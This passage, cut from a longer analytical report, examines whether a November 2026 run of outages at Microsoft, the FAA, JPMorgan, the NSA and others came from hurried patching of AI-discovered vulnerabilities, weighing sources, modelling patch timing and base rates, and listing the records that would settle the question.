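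Perlroth hedged her claim about the outages, saying she did not want to "get out over [her] skis". She wrote only that what she was hearing "does not contradict" the official message that most of the trouble came from "screwy updates". That is a weak claim, because the term can cover any faulty change, including a badly planned network upgrade. She was more confident about the general trend, which she said was beginning to form "a collective picture".

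Her claim that the number of flaws had tripled is hard to check. Lichtenberg understood her to mean high- and critical-severity flaws, which the public counts he consulted do not list separately. In the recount he cites, there were 2.3 times as many CVEs of all severities through October as in the same months of 2025, and nearly four times as many in October alone. Tripling is therefore a fair description of the autumn but too high for the year as a whole.

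The thread drew more than a million views, and journalists at Fox News and CNN recommended it. The recommendations that Raw Story quotes praise the explanation but add no evidence. In one, the chess champion Garry Kasparov wrote that her book had become "painfully relevant".

### What banks and the NSA reportedly told Congress

That night, the Washington Sun published what seemed to be the evidence Perlroth lacked. It reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix AI-found flaws had caused the week's outages. It cited three unnamed people familiar with the private conversations, who said the fixes had "temporarily overwhelmed the systems". Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) reproduces part of the report, in which a congressional official says that organizations were pushing through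 many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for". Perlroth pointed her readers to the report and wrote, "Sounds like this was, actually, the case."

The report covered less than many readers assumed. It came out on a Tuesday and described "this week's" outages. Read literally, that means the bank failures on Monday and the NSA's on Tuesday, but not Microsoft's or the FAA's from the week before. Bank executives could also speak with authority only about their own systems, not about Microsoft's email gateways or the FAA's routers.

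The executives' account also reached the public second-hand, through people who knew about their conversations with members of Congress and spoke to a reporter. Stanciuc wrote that her publication had not verified the report. The executives also had a reason to favor this explanation, since an outage caused by urgent security work sounds more excusable than one caused by a careless update. But they were also admitting that AI had found serious flaws in their systems.

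"Overwhelmed" could mean that servers failed under the load of many simultaneous installations and restarts, or that staff had too many patches to check. Either could happen even if none of the patches were faulty. An incompatible patch can break a system even if it is the only one installed that month. Staged rollouts would help in all three cases, but better patches from suppliers would help only with incompatibility.

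Later reporting strengthened the claim about the NSA outage. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources, as well as Clayton, linking the outage to the patching of PHP. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

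The best support for the patching explanation of the bank outages came from Warner's office. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), his spokesperson linked botched patches to both the NSA failure and the "banking outages". But Warner's office may have learned this from the same conversations with banks, so it does not count as independent confirmation. Forlini also cites an October CNBC report that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. At least one large bank was therefore changing a great deal of software at the time, though this does not connect any particular change to an outage.

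Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), from a little-known fact-checking site, rated the Sun's main claim "misleading" and the wider explanation "unproven". It argued that the explanations given by the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict the report. "Unproven" was a fair verdict on 18 November, but these explanations are mostly compatible with the report. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, which a patch can contain, and the NSA blamed scheduled maintenance, when organizations often install patches. Only the FAA's account of a network upgrade is hard to reconcile with the claim that security fixes caused every outage.

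### Officials endorse the mechanism

Warner's statement of 17 November described the mechanism more fully than any other official's. Describing what "appears to be happening", he said that AI could now find flaws across huge numbers of systems, which put pressure on companies and agencies to patch those flaws immediately, "often all at once". This strained systems "that weren't built to handle that pace of change", he said. Starks (2026) quotes the statement in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*.

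He called the assessment preliminary and said investigators still had to "get to the bottom of these incidents". IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that the statement named no affected system and gave no technical findings. A day later, his spokesperson was more specific about the banks and the NSA.

Warner, the incoming chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are…*. Outages caused by a secretive rush to patch would strengthen his case for such a law.

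Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a shorter version of this explanation in Manila on 18 November. He told reporters that companies' patching efforts were at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works", according to Reuters. He was describing what patching can do in general and did not link it to a named outage. His main purpose was to reassure people that the country was not under attack, and patching was a more comforting cause than foreign hackers.

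At a House hearing the same day, Clayton said that "the rate of patching, the rate of upgrading of systems, is increasing". He attributed this to advances in computing power and applications. Starks points out that the administration's witnesses did not say AI had found the flaws. Clayton also stressed the age of the equipment. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports him saying that some systems combine parts from several decades and that mixing old and new on one network makes upgrades difficult. Old equipment can make any upgrade fail, including one unrelated to security.

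Representative James Walkinshaw objected when Clayton called the outages unrelated. Walkinshaw said they were "not coincidences", because everyone was "frantically patching systems" as attacks increased. He also complained about deep cuts to CISA's staff and budget, so he too had a political point to make.

Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was more cautious. He said it was "possible" that faster discovery and patching "could cause more frequent outages", but that the pace of patching was vital to security. Both claims could be true even if security patches caused none of November's outages.

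Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, thought attention to the "vulnpocalypse", a nickname also used by Perlroth for the flood of AI-found flaws, might have distracted organizations from preparing for every kind of technical failure. Being able to keep working through an outage helps whether the cause is a security patch, a router or an attack.

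On 6 October, six weeks before the NSA's network failed, former NSA director Paul Nakasone called the agency's AI-focused reorganization "probably needed" to keep up with faster cyberthreats, according to Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*. He warned that the reorganization's success would depend on how well the agency carried it out. His remarks were about the restructuring and do not support any explanation of the outage.

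### What security executives claimed

Executives at security companies often know how their customers install patches, but most also sell something they say will help. Yuval Itzchakov's company, A Security, builds automated systems that attack software to find its weaknesses. He described emergency fixes being installed without full testing, and told Reuters that the "speed and scale of change is itself a source of failure".

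Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, wrote that "some of the recent outages are a consequence of a deluge of patches", but he did not say which outages. His company adds to the number of patches with its own enlarged releases, and it sells security products to the organizations that have to install the patches.

Two technology executives told Forlini that the problem was how people approve fixes. Amit Shah of InstaLILY AI, a software company, said that an AI model might find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the repair would break. The person approving the patch then sees a recommendation, but not the other systems the patch affects. Jeff Collins of WanAware, which sells tools for managing technology, said that testing still happens "at human speed".

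Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance gave the closest thing to first-hand testimony: "We don't always have time to fully test every update". He attributed this to the number of updates and attackers' ability to exploit known flaws. He was describing a common difficulty and gave no figures for how often it happens or how many outages result.

Anne Neuberger's estimate that AI lets companies find ten times as many flaws concerns the start of this chain. She also told Reuters that AI was a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. This view suits her interests as a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but Carlini and colleagues expect something similar in the long run.

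On 22 November, Brad Smith of Microsoft described the danger of hurried patching but told CBS News that his own company's outage "was not linked to AI". His denial is more credible because blaming a global rush to patch would have been easier for Microsoft than admitting to a defect that had gone unnoticed since July.

Joe Levy, the chief executive of the security company Sophos, made the broadest claim. In an interview published on 25 November, *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be Fueling Outages* (Alspach, 2026), he said that much of the disruption came from organizations taking "preemptive steps to patch, update, harden and change the configurations" to prepare for future attacks by AI agents, which would be more powerful than the current ones.

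Levy's version includes hardening as well as patching, so it could explain outages that the narrower argument cannot. For example, an administrator who switches off an old login method in case an AI agent attacks it may lock out 500 employees without having patched anything. Including hardening also makes the claim harder to test, because almost any change to a computer system could count as preparation. An investigator would have to find out why someone made the change, and the reason is rarely public.

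Levy said that preemptive work explained many of the recent incidents but "doesn't necessarily explain all of them". One exception he gave was an attack through the web company Optimizely, which affected an estimated 180 organizations and was probably the card-stealing attack that Kuo describes. Levy based his judgement on what organizations had disclosed about the incidents, but those disclosures rarely mention security work, so he also relied heavily on his general knowledge of what customers were doing.

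Sophos had something to gain, since Levy used the same interview to promote its monitoring service and a new product called CISO Advantage, which helps technology contractors assess their customers' security. But he also called it "harmful" to blame AI attacks for every disruption, even though a security company could probably have sold more by encouraging that fear.

### The claim hardens

By 2 December the explanation had become more definite. On a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, the host James Lindsay said the cause "appears to have been efforts to patch vulnerabilities" found by AI. His introduction covered the whole series of outages and added Delta Air Lines and the insurer Allstate to the list. He suggested that a delayed flight or a few hours without access to a bank account might be a minor inconvenience worth accepting to prevent a much worse attack.

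His guest, Adam Segal, who directs the Council's digital policy programme, separated attacks that use newly found flaws from outages caused by rushing to patch them. When Lindsay asked for examples of the second kind, Segal said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026) that Microsoft's outage "seems to be that type" and that the FAA's "seems to have been some type of update as well".

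Segal had no product to sell and said "seems" both times, but he went further than the published findings. Microsoft had described a fix to its gateway software without saying that it closed a vulnerability, and Smith had denied a link to AI ten days earlier. The FAA outage followed the replacement of copper lines with fiber, which could be called an update, but nothing disclosed so far shows that it was a security patch.

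At first the claim only did not contradict the official message. Two weeks later it was the apparent explanation for the whole series, although the new evidence for it concerned only the NSA and the banks.

### The argument in five steps

The speakers emphasized different parts of the reasoning. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. AI helps people to find many more software flaws than before.
2. Attackers have similar tools, so they can turn knowledge of a flaw into an exploit quickly.
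3. Each day that a flaw stays open has therefore become more dangerous.
4. Organizations respond by installing fixes sooner and cutting tests short.
5. More changes with less testing cause more failures.

The evidence that people are finding more flaws is strong. The number of new catalogue entries has doubled, and Microsoft's monthly releases have grown roughly tenfold or more.

There is also good evidence that attackers have access to similar tools. An open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits by September, and Google had found an AI framework built to turn patches into attacks. Attackers may not even need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit well before the public patch, after he had heard only roughly what the flaw was about. This is one programmer's experience, but it suggests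 that keeping a flaw private for 90 days protects users less than it used to, because rumours leak while maintainers prepare a fix.

Whether waiting to patch has become more dangerous depends on the flaw. In July, after Microsoft released more than 600 fixes in a month, Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) warned that organizations might have only hours to patch. That is about right for the PHP flaws, but the median exploited flaw in VulnCheck's data had been public for 80 days. Attackers are known to have used only about 1% of the year's flaws, so organizations may hurry to fix many that nobody will attack.

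The claim that organizations cut tests short has the least evidence. Itzchakov and Steinhauer both say it happens, but neither gives a number. The Qualys records that Abbasi describes look more like organizations falling behind than rushing. But those records end before the large increase in flaws, and an organization can fall behind on most fixes while rushing a few.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that tests get shorter. Even if that claim is false, outages could still increase, because more changes cause more failures at a constant change failure rate.

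If all five steps are right, there is reason to expect more failures in 2026 than in 2025. The steps don't address particular outages, so explaining JPMorgan's also requires knowing which change took down its systems and why the bank made it.

### How long should an organization wait?

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how outages could increase without anybody making a mistake. Like Beattie and colleagues in 2002, it compares the risk of a bad patch with the risk of an attack on an unpatched system.

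Suppose a company waits t days before installing a fix. Its expected cost is

**hBt + Cq · exp(−t/T)**

The first part, hBt, is the cost of staying exposed, where h is the chance that an attacker breaks in through the flaw on any given day and B is the cost of a break-in. The second part is the cost of a bad fix. An outage costs C, and q is the chance that the fix would cause one if the company installed it immediately, without testing. The chance of an outage falls as the company waits, because other users discover problems and the supplier corrects them. T is the number of days it takes for about 63% of bad fixes to be discovered, and about 63% of the rest are discovered in the next T days.

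Each extra day of waiting adds hB to the cost of exposure. It also reduces the expected cost of a bad fix, by a lot at first and then by less and less. The company should install the fix when the two amounts are equal, which happens after

**T · ln(Cq / (hBT))** days,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose an outage does 1 unit of damage and a break-in does 5. Suppose also that an untested fix has a 4% chance of causing an outage, T is five days, and the daily chance of a break-in is 0.02%. Then Cq is 0.04 and hBT is 0.005, so their ratio is 8. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, and multiplying it by five days gives a best wait of about 10.4 days. By then the chance that the fix causes an outage has fallen from 4% to 0.5%.

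If AI makes attackers four times as likely to break in on any given day, the ratio falls from 8 to 2 and the best wait falls to 3.5 days. The company then accepts a 2% chance of an outage from each fix, four times as high as before.

| Daily chance of a break-in | Wait | Chance of a break-in while waiting | Chance of an outage from the fix | Expected cost, as a share of one outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
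| 0.02% | 10.4 days | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.08%, same wait | 10.4 days | 0.8% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 0.08%, new best wait | 3.5 days | 0.3% | 2% | 3.4% |

A company that kept to its old schedule would have fewer outages than one that hurried, but its expected cost would be higher because of the break-ins. Hurrying cuts the expected cost by about a quarter. It is the company's best option, though it still leaves the company worse off than before AI made attacks more likely.

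Outages increase further if companies also install more fixes. A company that installs 20 fixes a month would have an outage about every ten months at the old risk per fix and every two and a half months at the new one. If the number of fixes also tripled, it would have more than one outage a month. Outages can therefore become more common even when every organization chooses well, so a failed patch does not prove that somebody was careless.

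Under these assumptions, the outage risk at the best moment to install is hBT/C. It rises in proportion to the daily chance of a break-in until that chance reaches 0.16%, eight times its starting value. From then on, the company should install every fix immediately and accept the full 4% outage risk.

Finding bad fixes faster would help. If T fell from 5 days to 2.5 while attacks stayed at the higher level, the best wait would still be 3.5 days, but the outage risk would fall from 2% to 1%.

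### What the calculation omits

The results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. In the 2002 data, 18% of patches were bad, and users took about 18 days to find half of them, which corresponds to a T of about 26 days. With those values and everything else unchanged, the best wait still falls when attacks increase, from 50 days to 14. The 2002 figures overstate the danger of an outage, because not every revised patch had caused one.

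Losses from outages and break-ins also differ between organizations. An air traffic network may lose more from an outage than from most break-ins. If an outage caused a loss of ten units instead of one, the best wait in the original example would be 22 days. A single patching deadline for all systems would be too late for some and too early for others.

A constant daily chance of attack is unrealistic too. The chance is close to zero for most flaws and very high for a few, with a jump when the fix becomes public. A company that could tell them apart would install the few urgent fixes at once and test the others for weeks. The calculation treats every flaw as average, which makes the trade-off look worse than it needs to be. It also leaves out temporary protection, such as a firewall rule that blocks the attack while staff test the fix.

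In the formula, waiting makes a fix safer because other people install it first. Beattie and colleagues recognized that this works less well if everyone waits. If most organizations hurry instead, they find bad fixes sooner, but many more of them have already installed the fix when the problem appears. A company that relies on its own tests also needs staff to run them, and if the number of fixes triples while the number of testers stays the same, each fix gets a third of the attention.

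The calculation also treats each fix as an independent risk. In practice, fixes arrive in bundles and can interfere with each other, and staff who install thirty in one night may struggle to tell which one caused a failure. Many organizations also install the same urgent fix in the same week, so their outages would cluster even if the average number per year barely changed. A cluster in one week of November might therefore be due to a shared deadline or to chance.

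Some faults do not appear however long a company waits. With a T of five days, a fix that has run for three months without trouble has less than a one in a billion chance of causing an outage. But Microsoft's July gateway fix had run worldwide for more than three months before it brought down Exchange Online. Only a particular kind of load could reveal the defect.

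## Do the facts tie the outages to security patches?

An outage supports the patch velocity argument if a change caused it, the change fixed a vulnerability, and the operator tested the change less than it would have without pressure from attackers. Among the November outages, only the NSA's has on-the-record evidence that a security fix was involved, and there is no public evidence that any of the operators cut testing short.

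### Two readings of Microsoft's July fix

On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Adam Segal blamed the rush to patch for Microsoft's outage and for "a lot of the company outages so far". Microsoft's final report, published 12 days earlier, describes a defect in Windows and doesn't mention a vulnerability.

The Windows fix was almost certainly not part of Microsoft's public July security release. Microsoft wrote that the defect was "specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online" and absent from the standard version of Windows. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) likewise describes a Windows fix made only for the gateway servers. Segal's reading is plausible from the date alone, because the July release was Microsoft's largest up to then and contained hundreds of fixes. TechSpot's *Microsoft's latest Patch Tuesday fixes 570 security bugs* (2026) compares that total with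 200 in June, while Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft just released its biggest Patch Tuesday ever*, counted 622.

The fix may still have closed a security hole. Microsoft probably would not have published a CVE entry for it, because only Microsoft runs these gateways. If the fix did close a hole, Segal would be right about its purpose, but there would still be little sign of haste, because Microsoft had load-tested it and then run it for more than three months.

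Urgent security work elsewhere could still have contributed. Planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity on the day of the outage, and Microsoft's summary does not give the purpose of that maintenance. If engineers had taken servers offline to install urgent security fixes, patching would have been one of the three triggers. Microsoft's engineers were also handling a record number of vulnerabilities in July, so they may have examined the gateway fix less closely than usual. Both possibilities are reasonable, but nobody has offered evidence for either. Microsoft also considers the reduced capacity normal, so the gateways should have coped with it whatever the maintenance was for.

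Brad Smith argued more broadly that the outages are connected to the rush to patch. Silverman reports that he told CBS News "the whole information infrastructure of the world is in effect being upgraded right now". This claim covers upgrades as well as patches, so it could include the FAA's move from copper to fiber. But the FAA had to replace its copper lines anyway. If every modernization project counts as a response to AI-found flaws, almost any outage will fit the argument.

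### A security update that did break email

The October 2026 Windows updates provide a clearer example. After the updates, some servers running Exchange Server, the version of Microsoft's email software that organizations run on their own machines, had trouble handling email, according to *Microsoft Exchange Workaround for Windows Server Updates* (Abdullahi, 2026). Microsoft told administrators to raise a limit in the Windows settings and restart the server. Windows Forum's *Exchange Server Breaks After October 2026 Windows Updates* (2026) adds that the problem affected Windows Server versions from 2016 to 2025, and that Microsoft advised keeping the updates installed.

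In this case, a security update disrupted a service people depend on, a month before the November outages. It illustrates the trade-off that the patch velocity argument describes. An organization that installed the updates on the day of release, 13 October, could have run into the problem before a workaround existed, while one that waited a week would have known about both the problem and the workaround.

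It is also an example of good evidence, because administrators could identify the updates by number, recognize the symptom and apply a specific remedy. The nearest equivalent for the November outages is Jay Clayton's statement that systems at the NSA did not restart after staff patched PHP, but his statement leaves out which fix they installed and what went wrong with it.

### Was November unusual?

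The outages might have come close together by chance. Judging this requires knowing how often such failures happen in an ordinary period, and the available counts give only a rough idea.

*Fewer outages reported in 2026* (Robb, 2026), published in August, reported that the Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators, had found outages becoming less common. That finding came before the year's largest security releases, and it concerns data centers, which can run perfectly while a faulty update stops the software inside them. By contrast, DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* cites a register of energy incidents that shows more physical failures. Both can be right because they count different events, but neither measures how often software changes fail. No monthly count of major outages that includes November appears to be public.

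Large outages were already frequent by mid-2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) lists ten by 30 July at Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google, Verizon and Cloudflare, or about one every three weeks across the five companies. A top-ten list always has ten entries, so it gives only a minimum and can't show whether 2026 was worse than 2025.

Similar clusters of outages happened before the surge in AI-found flaws. In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's Azure cloud service failed for eight hours, a week after a more disruptive failure at Amazon Web Services. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* lists an airline, an airport and a large telecoms company among those affected. On 19 November 2025, Microsoft 365 users lost access to files just after an outage at Cloudflare. Neowin's *After Cloudflare outage, Microsoft 365 is now down as files become unusable* (2025)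 quotes Microsoft blaming a network access policy. *Microsoft 365 January 2026 The Fourth Outage in a Month* (2026), a weaker source from mohitmishra786's personal blog, counts four Microsoft 365 outages that January. All of these outages happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Microsoft had another network failure in July 2026. Messageware's *microsoft 365 down a maintenance bug not an attack* (2026) attributes it to a bug in an automated maintenance system, which cut off a data center in the western United States for nearly five hours. Within half an hour, Downdetector had 2,403 reports, 83 times the usual number. The next day, University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026) recorded that Microsoft had reversed a networking change, probably in response to the same failure. Neither source mentions a security fix.

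A simple calculation shows how much depends on the base rate. Suppose that failures large enough to make national news are independent of each other and equally likely at any time. If they average m per six days, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k of them in a particular six-day period as

**e^(−m) · m^k / k!**

Seven operators had failures in the six days from 12 to 17 November. In the last column below, the six days can start at any time of year, which makes such a cluster much easier to find.

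| Average failures per week | Chance of seven or more in a particular six days | How often such a cluster appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 31,000 | About once a century |
| 2 | 1 in 510 | About once every two years |
| 3 | 1 in 61 | About three times a year |

Chance is a very poor explanation for November if one such failure a week is normal, but it is enough if three a week is normal. Five cloud and telecoms companies alone produced at least one every three weeks, so adding every large bank, airline, hotel chain, consumer technology company and government agency could plausibly bring the total to anywhere in this range.

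The total also depends on what people count. *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) lists one more than the seven used here. Once email and air traffic control had failed on consecutive days, journalists had a reason to report a hotel chain's sign-in problems. By December, James Lindsay had added Delta and Allstate on his podcast, saying Allstate's website had been down for nearly a week. Adding cases after people have noticed a pattern makes the pattern look stronger.

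However, attention cannot explain the size of the largest failures. The ground stop was the longest nationwide one in 25 years, and Microsoft lost most of its email service for almost a day. November stands out for these two outages, but their published causes give little support to the patch velocity argument. The best evidence for the argument concerns the failures at the NSA and the banks, which would have been less remarkable in another month.

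The timing is only weak evidence that patching caused the outages. Microsoft released its November security updates on 10 November, two days before the first outage and a week before the last. But the weeks after these monthly releases make up nearly a quarter of the year, so a cluster of outages unrelated to patching would start in one of them almost one time in four.

### Eight times the fixes, one installation

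Some of the most striking figures in the debate are counts of fixes, but a fix can't break anything until it is installed. Microsoft released about 170 fixes in October 2025 and about 1,400 in October 2026. Each month's Windows fixes come in one bundle, so a company with 1,000 Windows servers makes about 1,000 installations in either month.

The number of failures is the number of installations multiplied by the change failure rate. If one installation in 500 fails, this company has two failed servers in both October 2025 and October 2026. With eight times as many fixes, failures would rise eightfold only if the failure rate did.

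Whether the rate rises depends on why updates fail. Some failures come from the installation itself, such as a restart in the wrong order, and don't depend on how many fixes the update contains. Others come from a mistake in a particular fix, and an update with more fixes is more likely to include one. Two fixes that are harmless separately can also cause a fault together. There are 14,365 possible pairs among 170 fixes and 979,300 among 1,400, or 68 times as many.

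The table starts from an invented figure, a 2% chance that an update with 170 fixes causes an outage at a company. It then increases the number of fixes to 1,400 under each assumption.

| Source of the risk | 170 fixes | 1,400 fixes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation itself | 2% | 2% | None |
| Each fix, independently | 2% | 15% | Nearly 8 times |
| Each pair of fixes, independently | 2% | 75% | About 37 times |

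Bundling fixes therefore does not make them safe. If each fix carries its own risk, a bundle eight times as large is almost eight times as likely to cause an outage. The increase is slightly less than eightfold because a bundle with two bad fixes still causes only one outage.

The last row is certainly too high. Most fixes change unrelated programs, and many of Microsoft's apply to products that a particular company doesn't use. If 75% of companies had suffered an outage after October's release, it would have been obvious before November. The true figure probably lies between the first two rows, but public data do not show where.

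Some fixes also come separately, so a company that had to install an emergency PHP fix as well as its usual Windows update made an extra change, probably in a hurry. More suppliers were issuing fixes too. The number of installations has therefore probably risen, though by much less than the number of fixes. None of the operators hit in November has published how many changes it made that month or what share of them failed.

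### What happened when a company doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when an organization makes many more changes. It stud
ies a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output. The data cover 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

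Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers by then, so its total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer's load doubled.

The share of changes reviewed by at least one other person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Some human reviews are only a click to approve, and the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

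Even so, the changes did not fail more often by the study's measure. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and reversals by 1.4. With 3.1 times the volume and a slightly lower reversal rate, the company as a whole probably had two to three times as many reversals as before.

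This supports the part of the patch velocity argument that depends on volume, but not the claim that thinner checking raises the failure rate.

The comparison with security patching has limits. The study has no data on incidents, and a reversal is different from an outage. Most reversals happen without customers noticing, and a serious incident can end with a new fix instead. The developers were also writing new code for their own product, and they did not have to fix a flaw before attackers used it. A bank that installs a supplier's patch is changing software it did not write and may not be able to read.

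Adopting AI also raised output more in newer code. Output rose by about 44% in repositories (collections of code) that the company had created since 2022, and by about 12% in older ones, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The company therefore added most of its extra changes to its newer software. Officials worried mainly about old systems in banks and government, where the same increase in changes might cause more damage.

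### Old systems, AI-written code, staff cuts and complexity

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's largest cloud failures mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Millward cites figures from Splunk, which sells monitoring software, that attribute 43% of downtime to network and computing environments, 24% to application or infrastructure failures, and about 30% to cybersecurity. None of these categories separates out failed security patches, which could fall into any of them.

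**Ageing systems** are a good explanation for the FAA outage, which L3Harris blamed on two incompatible types of router on a network that combined old copper lines and new fiber. They are a poor explanation for Microsoft's outage, which affected its newest and most powerful servers most. Age and patching can also contribute to an outage together. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade old systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them. On that view, the need to patch leads businesses to change old equipment, and the equipment's age makes the patch more likely to fail.

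Raj Rajarajan of City St George's, University of London, gave Grantham-Philips and colleagues almost the opposite explanation, suggesting that much of today's infrastructure was not built for the computing demands of large AI services. Microsoft's gateways did fail under heavy load, but the company attributed that load to Teams and the daily peak in North America. Dataminr's *Understanding Recent Outages and Evaluating Proper Responses* (2026) says the outages point to system strain and maintenance problems. That is true of several of them, but patching is a kind of maintenance, so this is little evidence against the patch velocity argument.

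AI-written code is harder to assess. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined software repositories from 224 organizations, mostly prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of their pull requests contained traceable signs of AI use, and the true share is presumably higher because much AI use leaves no trace. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with them.

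By June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code had also fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes that used AI and 46% for changes that apparently did not, so code that people wrote themselves was getting less attention too. Fewer comments do not prove that more faults slipped through, and the firm that He and colleagues studied saw no rise in its reversal rate. These organizations also develop AI, and banks may work very differently.

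JPMorgan's software bug and Apple's internal update could both involve AI-written code, but neither company has disclosed how it produced the code. If AI wrote a faulty security fix that caused an outage, AI-written code and security patching would both be correct explanations. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is "not quite as good" at creating patches as at exploiting flaws.

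**Staff cuts and complexity** are the main causes of the outages, according to the programmer Breck-McKye (2026) in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*. He argues that cloud computing let companies do without the people who used to run their servers, and that free code libraries let programmers stop learning how each part works. Companies then replaced specialists with generalists, who are less likely to notice a problem or to have the standing to raise the alarm. He writes that the outages have no known immediate cause in common, but resemble each other because each happened in a system too complicated for anyone to understand fully.

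Microsoft's outage supports the argument's point about complexity, because the failure spread between regions despite barriers meant to contain it. Office Watch noted on 16 November that Microsoft had not yet explained why those barriers failed. But Breck-McKye, writing on 15 November, relied on a theory that a network configuration failure had cut Microsoft's data centers off from each other. In its own reports, Microsoft attributes the outage to a defect in the gateway software.

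The evidence about staffing is weaker. Breck-McKye describes a change across the industry over about ten years and gives no staffing figures for any of the operators. At least one large bank, Bank of America, had reportedly hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws. Staff cuts could still matter elsewhere if the people who left knew the old systems.

Complexity and the loss of specialists also developed slowly, so they explain why systems are fragile better than why several failed in one week. A sudden increase in patching could better explain the timing, if investigators found that patches were involved. An outage could also require both a fragile system and a hurried change.

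### The records that would decide it

Most large organizations keep a log of changes to important systems, recording when and why each change was made and who approved it. For most of the November outages, a few entries in these logs would probably be enough to determine whether a security patch was involved.

| Outage | Record to check | Finding that would support hurried patching |
|---|---|---|
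| Microsoft | The July fix's change request and test plan; the reason for November's maintenance | The fix closed a vulnerability and engineers shortened its tests, or urgent patching had reduced capacity |
| FAA | Software versions and update dates for both types of router | A recent security update had made the routers incompatible |
| JPMorgan Chase | Changes in the days before 16 November; the date the bug entered the code | A security fix introduced the bug or exposed an older one |
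| United Airlines | Changes to the failed system that day and the previous weekend | Staff reversed or repaired a security fix to restore service |
| NSA | The PHP maintenance plan, test results and restart logs | Staff skipped their normal tests, and the patch or the restart caused the failure |
| Apple | The purpose and approval history of the internal update | Apple released the update early to close a vulnerability |
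| Marriott | Changes to its sign-in system before 17 November | A security fix or hardening measure blocked valid logins |

The reason for a change matters as much as its date. Suppose a log shows that JPMorgan installed a security fix on Sunday and that payments slowed on Monday. The fix still might not be the cause if the same fault had appeared on servers without it. Removing the fix from a test copy of the system and then reinstalling it would give better evidence. If the fault disappears and then returns, the fix very probably caused it.

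Testing the more general claim that haste raises the risk would require logs from many organizations. Each organization would compare the change failure rate of its emergency security fixes with that of its routine ones. Emergency fixes often go into more important or more exposed systems, where a failure is more likely to cause an outage, so the comparison would have to account for that difference. It could do so by comparing fixes to the same system, some of which staff tested for weeks and others for hours.

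## How organizations and governments are trying to patch faster without more outages

Most attempts to patch faster without causing more outages start with ranking flaws, so that staff can rush out fixes for the ones attackers are likely to exploit and test the other fixes properly.

### Ranking flaws by likely attack

The simplest way to rank flaws for patching is by recorded attacks. A company first patches the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, but a flaw is added to that list only after attackers have used it against someone.

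FIRST, the association of security response teams, runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which gives each CVE a daily estimate of the chance that somebody will try to exploit it within 30 days. The estimates come from a statistical model of past attacks, and the model's inputs include whether exploit code is public.

FIRST compared this method with ranking by severity, using figures for October 2023. At the start of that month, 139,473 catalogued flaws had a severity score. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them in the next 30 days.

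| Rule | Flaws to patch | Attacked flaws covered | Attacked flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more out of 10 | 80,024 | 3,166 | 686 |
| Predicted chance of attack of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 1,417 |

The severity rule covers more of the attacked flaws but requires 21 times as many patches as the prediction rule, and 96% of those patches are for flaws that nobody was seen attacking that month. The prediction rule misses over a third of the attacked flaws. A company can lower the 10% threshold to miss fewer, but it will then have more flaws to patch.

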